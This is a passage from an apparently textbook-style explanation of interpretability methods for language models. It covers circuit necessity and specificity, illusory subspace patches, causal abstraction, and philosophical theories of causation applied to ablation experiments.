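Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged together with other evidence. Such evidence is easier to gather from artificial networks than from patients, because an experimenter can test the same lesion on new questions and compare it with any number of others.

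### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made such comparisons in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with two to four billion weights each. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, sentences like the one about John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task, they looked for two kinds of circuit, one made of attention heads and whole MLPs (which they call components) and one made of single MLP neurons.

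They scored the units in two ways, with RelP and with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG estimates how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if an experimenter replaced a unit's value with its value on a corrupted text. If a is the unit's activation on the normal text and a′ its activation on the corrupted one, then

score = (a′ − a) × average gradient.

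The program measures the gradient of the log-probability at five points as it gradually changes the corrupted text's token vectors into those of the normal text. If a unit's activation is 3 on the normal text and 1 on the corrupted text, and the average gradient is 0.4, the score is −0.8, so patching should lower the log-probability by about 0.8. EAP-IG changes the whole text rather than one neuron at a time, as Dai and colleagues' score does. It can therefore score all the units together, but each score is an approximation.

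Li and Subramani defined a task's circuit as the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then zeroed the circuit and tested the model on 200 other examples.

Because removing any large set of units is likely to do some harm, they also removed a *matched random control*, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units of each type. Their measure is

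necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right when intact, 72% after losing the control set and 27% after losing the circuit. Necessity is then (72 − 27) / 90 = 0.5. Despite its name, this score measures importance, because a circuit could score 0.5 even if the model still answered many questions correctly without it.

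To test specificity, they compared removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of the other tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without each of the other five tasks' circuits.

Both terms concern accuracy on the same task. If the gap is near zero, the circuit found for addition is no more important for addition than the circuit found for science questions. The table gives averages over tasks and models, except in the last column, which gives the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit:

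| Units | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Components | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The EAP-IG circuits made of components were important and appeared consistently, but they were hardly specific. With RelP, the gap averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

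The composition of the EAP-IG circuits explains part of this result. The circuit for addition contained all 28 MLPs of Llama-3.2-3B and about 24 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing nearly all of a model's MLPs would ruin almost any task, so one wouldn't expect a large gap. Too few MLPs remained outside the circuit for a control with equally many, so removing the control units probably damaged the model less. This makes the necessity scores for such circuits hard to interpret.

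In a further experiment, Li and Subramani avoided some of this problem by comparing the circuits of two tasks. They removed the components that both circuits shared and, separately, those that only one contained. For five of the six tasks, removing the components exclusive to the task hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

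In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads was an attention sink, which gave the marker at the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. Like a super weight, this head could be important for every task without containing information about any of them.

### Specific neurons that rarely recur

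The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did, and the gap was slightly larger when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for the circuits for the two sets of science questions.

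But these circuits covered little of what the method found on any one example. In a model with 240,000 neurons, the top 10% for an example is 24,000 neurons, and at a rate of 4%, only about 960 of them belong to the task's circuit. Even that overlap is more than chance would produce, since a randomly selected neuron would practically never appear in half of 1,000 lists. The other 96% of an example's top neurons vary from example to example, so a claim about the task's circuit doesn't cover them.

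For sentences like the one about John and Mary, removing the shared neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined this further in Gemma 2 2B, using features from a separately trained network in place of neurons. Removing the 256 features shared by most examples had no effect on accuracy either. When they removed the top-scoring features of each example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

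Removing neurons that respond to the format of a question might also lower accuracy on other tasks. However, the questions about colours and the science questions both ask for the letter of an option, and their neuron circuits hardly overlapped, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

The two scoring methods also often selected different units for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one. For the same task, the overlap between the two methods' circuits averaged 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If each circuit has 100 units, that means about 37 shared components or 28 shared neurons. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 for components. A circuit can therefore be important and specific to its task without being the only one that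 a reasonable method would find.

### Controls for a claim of specificity

Suppose a researcher finds 50 neurons whose removal lowers a model's accuracy on capitals from 90% to 40%. Several other explanations have to fail before we can call the neurons specific to capitals:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Removing any 50 equally active neurons would do the same | Remove random neurons from the same layers that contribute about as much to the stream on these questions |
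| The method selects neurons that every task needs | Remove the neurons it selects for currencies, and test the capital neurons on currencies and ordinary text |
| Capitals are the harder task | Compare tasks with similar starting margins, and report changes in the margin as well as in accuracy |
| The neurons stood out by luck | Select them on some questions and test them on others, with new countries and wordings |
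| The neurons supply a constant | Replace their values with those from questions about other capitals |

Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given question, so matching the random neurons by number and layer is not enough. Neurons selected for currencies make a better comparison, because they were selected for their influence by the same method. But they too may be inactive on questions about capitals, so the size of the change matters.

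The comparison tasks should share as much as possible with the original. If the researcher tests only arithmetic and grammar, neurons needed for every question about countries will look specific to capitals. A question about France's currency requires the model to recognise the country but not to name its capital. A question about France's largest city also has the answer "Paris", so worse performance on it would suggest that the neurons promote that word or the country's association with it.

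The last control in the table tests something narrower than the others do. Neurons that supply a constant only on questions about capitals could be specific to that task without selecting the right capital.

If the 50 neurons pass all these tests, the researcher can say that removing them affects the capitals task much more than the other tasks tested. Like the list of Donkey Kong transistors, this claim depends on which tasks were compared.

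## Interventions that change an answer by a route the model does not use

The controls for specificity test which tasks an intervention affects, but not how it affects them. An intervention can change only the intended answer, yet do so by sending a signal along a route that is inactive in ordinary runs. An experimenter who overlooks this will wrongly conclude that the model ordinarily uses that route.

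The risk is greatest when the unit is a direction. A model may represent "the country is France" as a pattern across many neurons instead of in any one of them. To patch such a pattern, the experimenter chooses a direction v (a list of weights, one per neuron, scaled to length 1) and changes only how far the activations extend along it. If b lists the neurons' activations on the text being run and a lists their activations on the other text, the patched activations are

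b + (a · v − b · v) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace of the activations can change a model's answer even in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the behaviour.

### A disconnected neuron and a dormant one

Suppose an MLP has two neurons. The *disconnected* neuron has an activation of 4 on a text about France and 0 on a text about Italy, but its write vector is zero, so it cannot affect the output. The *dormant* neuron has an activation of 0 on both texts, although each unit of activation would add 3 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome". On the text about Italy, that margin is −4. The experimenter now patches from the text about France into the text about Italy:

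| What the experimenter patches | Activations (disconnected, dormant) | Margin of "Paris" over "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | −4 |
| The disconnected neuron | (4, 0) | −4 |
| The dormant neuron | (0, 0) | −4 |
| Both neurons | (4, 0) | −4 |
| An equal mix of the two | (2, 2) | 2 |

For the equal mix, v is about (0.71, 0.71). The activations have a component along v of 2.83 on the text about France and 0 on the text about Italy, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or (2, 2). The patch turns a difference in the disconnected neuron into a change in the dormant one, which adds 6 to the margin and changes the answer to "Paris". By the usual test, this direction is sufficient for "Paris", yet patching the whole MLP has no effect.

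Many such mixtures are possible in real MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons writing to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent patterns of activation cancel out completely in the layer's output.

### Names and landmarks

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, mainly by its position, and the name movers in later layers use that signal. To find a direction for that position, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

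They then removed the disconnected part of each direction (for the stream, the part that the name movers do not read) and patched again. The table shows how much of the margin between the two names each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

| Place | Patch | Margin removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
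| MLP, layer 8 | Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | All activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Stream after layer 8 | Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream after layer 8 | Trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream after layer 8 | Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP behaves like the mix of two neurons. It loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, and the heads that supply the position signal write to it, which is independent evidence for it.

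In another test, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This lowered the margin more than the direction in the real MLP had. A successful patch in this layer is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned, because a patch can succeed as long as the layer receives the information and can write to the residual stream.

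They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching a trained direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP hardly changed the difference between the two cities' logits.

### How an edit can succeed in a layer that did not supply the fact

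A rank-one edit like ROME's works much like these patches, because the vector it adds to the layer's output depends on the activations' component along one direction. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction in an MLP, some rank-one edit makes the same change to the layer's output at the patched token. They also approximated ROME edits with interventions along a single direction, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, the interventions raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

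An edit can open a route that was previously inactive, which could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed even in layers where tracing finds little effect. This explanation doesn't show that any particular layer lacks the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider opening such a route a flaw in the edits, which are meant to change the model.

### What counts as using a direction

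In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They first argue that switching 4.2% of answers is a failure to find any structure, and conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller effect matters because the model spreads this signal over several components, so no single component needs to switch the answer. Both sides agree that the MLP plays little part in the task.

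The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger than that of the experiment on names. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass such a test but few of them to work for other facts. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because its test used new names and sentence templates.

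Wu and colleagues also argue that a genuine direction can fail the test for an illusion. They use a three-neuron toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. On an input x, the neurons have activations x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Both sides treat the third neuron as the one that carries the input. But its direction has a disconnected part, because raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Patching the third neuron from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part, the patch changes the output to only 1.8.

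That calculation omits a step of the original test, which is to rescale the remaining direction to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. The same test also gives 5 for an equal mix of the first two neurons, a direction Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. The test therefore cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network, which justifies Wu and colleagues' doubts about it. Wu and colleagues add that activations in real models naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part.

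The remaining disagreement is about what it means for a model to *use* a direction. Wu and colleagues count a direction as used if swapping its value between ordinary inputs changes the output as predicted. In their view, if the change travels by a route that does not normally carry the signal, the experimenter has discovered "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues also require the route to carry the signal when nobody intervenes.

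The two-neuron example shows why patching can't settle this. We can describe the MLP as one neuron that cannot affect the output and another that never fires, or as two signals that always cancel, one along (0.71, 0.71) that adds 6 to the margin and one along (0.71, −0.71) that subtracts 6. Both descriptions predict the same result for every patch. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling signals are possible but find them implausible, since nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain them, even one with random weights. The difference matters for a claim about how the model normally gets its answer, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to steer the output.

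Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of a trained direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, since the patch requires no training. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as (0.71, −0.71) does in the example.

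Directions found by DAS often have a larger effect than patching the whole state. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of the whole-state patch. DAS usually trains a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible. In fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Just before the output, this brought the direction's effect from far above that target to close to it. Much of the excess therefore comes from the training goal. In Makelov and colleagues' results, even the direction in the stream exceeds the whole-state patch (140.7% against 123.6%), but the gap is much smaller than the one between 46.7% and −8%.

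### Matching a network to an algorithm

Even if a patch uses the model's normal route, several explanations may predict its result. To compare them, researchers often write each one as a simple algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does.

The two-step algorithm for the question about Dallas returns "Sacramento" if we replace the value of its "state" variable with the value from a run on Oakland. An *interchange intervention* makes the same swap in the network by patching the units that supposedly represent the state. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if its variables can be mapped to the network's parts so that every such swap gives matching results in both. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the share that match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this framework to unify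 many methods, including activation patching, causal tracing and DAS.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether standards like this one single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

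Testing every way of deleting parts of the network revealed 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical functions, such as AND or OR, to its neurons. Starting from the algorithm gave no unique answer either. Two algorithms tested with interchange interventions both fitted the network perfectly, with 159 successful mappings in total.

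Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the numbers. If neurons A and B back each other up in parallel, then A alone, B alone and the pair are all sufficient circuits, and a full account would mention both neurons. Explanations that assign different functions to the same neuron can't be reconciled this way.

The median number of explanations, counted as interpreted circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. These results don't show how ambiguous explanations of language models are, because language models learn far more tasks but are also far larger.

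Some evidence comes from language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same output, and the remaining differences are too small relative to the margin to change the answer. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

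Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a unique explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it by several criteria.

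### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The mapping can also perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, some set of activations that would produce it.

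An unrestricted mapping can then work roughly like a lookup table. It identifies both inputs from their activations, looks up the algorithm's output after the swap, and supplies activations that make the network produce that output. The network's outputs would match the algorithm's perfectly even if the network had never computed the algorithm's intermediate step.

Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not. In untrained language models with random weights, they trained complicated mappings for an algorithm that completes sentences that contain two names. The results of all the swaps they tested matched the algorithm's predictions.

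One response is to allow only linear mappings, which represent each variable as a direction or a small set of directions. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly tracked the model's accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses one reason for the restriction, which is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored this way. But the restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear mapping captures, although the paper reports no known case of this in a large pretrained language model.

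Another response is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complicated mapping matched few of the swaps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping learned from some examples will work on others.

### A carried digit that the model does not need

These safeguards can fail even when used together. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. In the method taught at school, 27 + 64 requires carrying a 1 to the tens column, while 18 + 11 does not. If the model has a unit for the carried digit, patching that unit's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

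Rotating the axes of the activation space, as DAS normally does, did not find such a unit. A slightly more flexible linear mapping did, and it worked on problems held out of training. But the mapping had combined two directions, one that separated sums with a carry from those without, and another that raised or lowered the answer by 10. A similar mapping could link the carry to changes other than 10, which the school method would not predict.

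The direction that changes the answer may be active in ordinary runs, unlike Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction, and the direction that separates the sums may have some other function. The patched activations may therefore look normal, so checking for unusual activations won't reliably reveal the problem.

Removing both directions gave clearer evidence, because the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% when intact and about the same after two random directions were removed. The pair was sufficient to change 91 into 81 but not necessary for addition. The study acknowledges that other units might have made up for the loss, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use this route.

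## What theories of causation say about necessity and degree of importance

Philosophers discussed the problem of backups long before neural networks existed, using examples about assassins and stone-throwers. Their theories of causation differ on cases where either of two causes could have produced the effect, and these differences match choices an experimenter makes when removing a unit.

### Would the answer have come without it?

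David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). In his account, a later event *causally depends* on an earlier one if both happened and the later one would not have happened without the earlier one.

Ablation applies this test directly. In the toy model with neurons A and B, the answer "Paris" depends on each neuron in the conjunction. In the two backup arrangements, it depends on neither neuron individually, although the model would not have given that answer with both removed.

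In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't. The death doesn't depend on her taking aim, because he would have shot instead. Lewis therefore defined a cause as an event linked to its effect by a chain of events, each depending on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to shoot.

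The standby backup has the same structure. If the experimenter lets A fire, so that B stays silent, and deletes A's contribution from the stream only after B's layer, the model no longer answers "Paris". The answer depends on that contribution, which depends on A's firing, and this chain of dependence makes A a cause. The same reasoning doesn't work for the parallel backup, because B's contribution would produce the answer whatever happened to A's. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no clear judgements about them.

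### Dependence that does not carry through

Each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last event depending on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

A network can behave the same way. Suppose the margin for "Paris" starts at 1. An early neuron E lowers it by 2 but also switches on a later neuron L, which raises it by 2, so the margin ends at 1. Removing L lowers the margin to −1, and the model no longer answers "Paris". L fires only because of E, but removing E leaves the margin at 1, because E's reduction and L's increase both disappear.

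Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that dependence will often not be transitive in neural networks. The output may depend on one unit, and that unit on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one. Transitivity is guaranteed if every route from the earlier unit to the output passes through the later one, and the earlier unit can bring about every value the later one might take. Neither condition is likely to hold when the later unit is a neuron, because a neuron has many inputs and is only one of many routes to the output. The whole residual stream can be a unit that every route passes through, but it is too large to interpret easily.

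A search that keeps only units with a measurable effect on the output may therefore miss units that explain how the important ones get their values. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small model, continuing a numbered list with "4". An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that feeds into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of the output, and found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences.

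The search also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the test texts more than the behaviour. Mueller recommends using more varied texts to filter out such features. Including every local dependency would soon make a circuit unreadable. Mueller also recommends reading each arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim about only the two units it joins.

### A needed part of a sufficient set

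Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since there also had to be inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was a needed part of a set of conditions that was sufficient as a whole. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, the effect occurs if and only if

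(A and X) or Y,

where X is the rest of A's set and Y stands for all the other sufficient sets. To say that A caused this particular fire is often to claim, in addition, that A and X were present and Y was absent.

When an experimenter restores a unit in a corrupted run, X is everything the corrupted run still does correctly. Mackie also points out that people ask causal questions against an assumed background, which he calls the *causal field*. "What causes influenza?" can mean what distinguishes people who catch it from people who don't, either in general or only among those already exposed to the virus. A pair of prompts asking for the capitals of France and Italy also sets a field, because the request for a capital is part of the assumed background.

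The requirement that Y be absent causes problems when there are backups. In the parallel arrangement, both neurons' sufficient sets are present, so neither neuron counts as a cause. In the standby arrangement, the result depends on how we describe the rival to A. If the rival is B's firing, it was absent, so A is the cause. If the rival is B's being connected and ready to fire, it was present, because with B in place "Paris" follows whether or not A fires, and so A doesn't count as a cause.

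Mackie's account does explain how a unit can be necessary when neither of the two units it feeds is. His example is a cricketer whose injury keeps him from batting and from taking a vital catch. Either absence alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the loss, but the injury that caused both was. Similarly, an attention head that supplies "France" to both neurons A and B can be necessary for "Paris" even though neither neuron is.

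### Holding other units at their actual values

Halpern and Pearl make the description explicit by starting from a list of variables and the equations that determine them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of their definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. In all of them, an event is a cause of an outcome if

1. both actually occurred,
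2. the outcome depends on the event under some permitted setting of the other variables, and
3. no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in what they permit. The 2015 version only allows variables to be frozen at their actual values. For a neuron A that fired, the second condition then requires that

"Paris" is lost under do(A = 0, W = w\*),

where W is some set of other units, possibly empty, and w\* is their values in the normal run. The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow W to take values that it did not have, provided that A's firing would still be enough for "Paris" under certain further changes.

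In the standby backup, B's actual value is 0. If we hold B at 0 and silence A, the model no longer produces the answer, so A is a cause in all three versions. B's firing isn't a cause because B never fired. In Halpern's example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Her throw is a cause because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it.

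In the parallel backup, B's actual value is 1, and holding it there preserves the answer when A is set to 0. Under the 2015 definition, A's firing is therefore only part of a cause, and the full cause is the firing of both neurons. Under the earlier definitions, the experimenter may set B to 0, which makes the answer depend on A, so each neuron is a cause by itself. Halpern sees some merit in both results. Calling each neuron a cause fits many people's intuitions, but the 2015 definition distinguishes a parallel backup from a conjunction, in which each neuron is a full cause.

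Each definition corresponds to a different laboratory procedure:

| Definition | Experiment | A in the parallel backup | A in the standby backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | Remove A and let B respond | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Remove A and hold B at its normal value | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Remove B, then compare runs with and without A | Cause | Cause |

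Whether to freeze later units or let them respond depends on the question being asked. Letting them respond shows whether the model can do without A, while freezing them helps to show whether A produced the answer on this occasion.

Freezing can also mislead. In the boulder-like network, removing E has no effect if L can respond. If the experimenter removes E but holds L at its normal value, the margin rises to 3, so E appears to work against "Paris". If the experimenter keeps E's direct contribution to the margin but lets L become inactive, the margin drops to −1, so E appears to be a cause of "Paris". Halpern describes a similar case where an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only because a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. He suggests handling such cases by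 also considering which situations are normal. An experimenter can at least report the result with nothing frozen as well as the results with parts frozen.

The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. In the parallel backup, each neuron is only part of a cause under the 2015 definition, but it becomes a full cause if we add variables that record whether A alone, B alone or both produced the answer. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the causal model as an advantage, because it shifts the debate to which description of the world is better. Researchers know a network's equations exactly, but they still have to choose whether to describe it in neurons, heads or directions. The definition of a cause is also still disputed, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve definitions.

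### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller applies the distinction between overdetermination and preemption to real networks. In one example of overdetermination, two neurons both push a third towards its maximum, so removing either one barely changes the third. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, like the case of the two assassins. With preemption, Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the main unit and miss the backup, but if the backup makes up for the whole loss, ablation misses the main unit too.

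Mueller proposes keeping a unit if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting a high activation into it produces the behaviour. The second test would identify both of two neurons that back each other up. It would also include units that affect the output only by a route the model doesn't normally use, so more evidence is needed before keeping a unit that passes only this test.

It is uncertain how much ablation misses. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, which leaves each one detectable. The OR gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues later found in GPT-2 Small are some evidence that overdetermination occurs, at least in a small model. Mueller is concerned that some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, in which case the units that ablation misses would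 not be a random sample.

### Necessity and sufficiency as rates

For a whole set of cases, Pearl defined a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state in terms of a cause x and an effect y:

probability of necessity = P(y would fail without x, given that x and y both occurred)

probability of sufficiency = P(y would occur with x, given that neither occurred).

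For a drug, the probability of necessity is the chance that a patient who took it and recovered would not have recovered otherwise. Researchers cannot observe this in any trial, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Suppose 80% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. The drug may help 40% of patients and harm none, or it may help 60% and harm 20%. The probability of necessity is 50% in the first case (40/80) and 75% in the second (60/80).

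Tian and Pearl show that a randomised trial can only place the value between such limits, unless we also assume that the drug never does harm, in which case the value is the lower limit. Researchers are still trying to narrow the limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), for example, uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to do this.

A network removes the obstacle, because an experimenter can run the same question with and without a unit. (If the model picks its words at random, both runs must use the same random draws.) The two possibilities for the drug then become two results that anyone can tell apart by counting. For 100 questions:

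| | Unit only helps | Unit helps and harms |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the unit | 40 | 20 |
| Right only with the unit | 40 | 60 |
| Right only without the unit | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong with and without the unit | 20 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 50% | 75% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 67% | 100% |

In both columns, accuracy drops from 80% to 40% when the experimenter removes the unit. A study that reports only this drop discards information that medical researchers want but cannot get.

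Both probabilities still depend on the questions, the replacement value and which other units can respond. Restoring a unit's value in a run on a corrupted prompt measures a different kind of sufficiency from the one in the table, because the corrupted prompt changes much more than that unit.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Above association and intervention, the top rung of Pearl's ladder concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues use the ladder to compare what researchers claim with what their experiments support:

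| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program can predict refusals from a layer's activations | The activations carry information about refusal | The model uses that information to refuse |
| Patching a set of units changes the behaviour | Those units are enough to change it in this setting | The behaviour needs those units |
| Ablating a circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | This ablation has this effect | This is the only circuit, or it works the same way on other prompts |
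| Adding a vector makes the model refuse more often | The vector can control refusal | The vector is the model's own variable for refusal |

One view is that necessity for a particular text is a counterfactual claim, and that such claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too cautious for a specified neuron and replacement value, since rerunning the model on the text with that change gives the answer. The caution is more justified for claims about concepts, because nobody can rerun a model with only its "representation of France" changed without first establishing which activations make up that representation.

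In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, because verbs such as "encodes" may be conventional in the field and not meant causally.

### Dividing the credit

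The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, allows for interactions between units by averaging a unit's contribution over every order in which the units could be added. With two neurons there are only two orders, so

value of A = ½[D(A only) − D(neither)] + ½[D(both) − D(B only)],

where D is the margin with the named neurons intact. In the parallel backup, A adds 4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 2. In the conjunction, it adds nothing if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is again 2. B has the same value as A in both arrangements.

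Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on how close an event is to being decisive. If the outcome would depend on the event after a minimum of k other changes, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1).

An event that isn't a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and scores 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. In the parallel backup, A becomes decisive once B is removed, which is one change, so it scores 1/2. In the conjunction, A is already decisive and scores 1.

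| Arrangement | Margin lost by removing A alone | Shapley values of A and B | Responsibility of A and B for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 3 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Parallel backup | 0 | 2 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Standby backup | 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Conjunction | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Shapley values always add up to the loss from removing both neurons, so they can serve as shares of the credit. But they are the same for a backup and a conjunction, even though removing one neuron affects the two very differently. Responsibility distinguishes these two but ignores the size of a contribution. In the additive arrangement, A and B contribute 3 and 2 to the margin, yet they have the same responsibility because either one alone keeps the margin positive.

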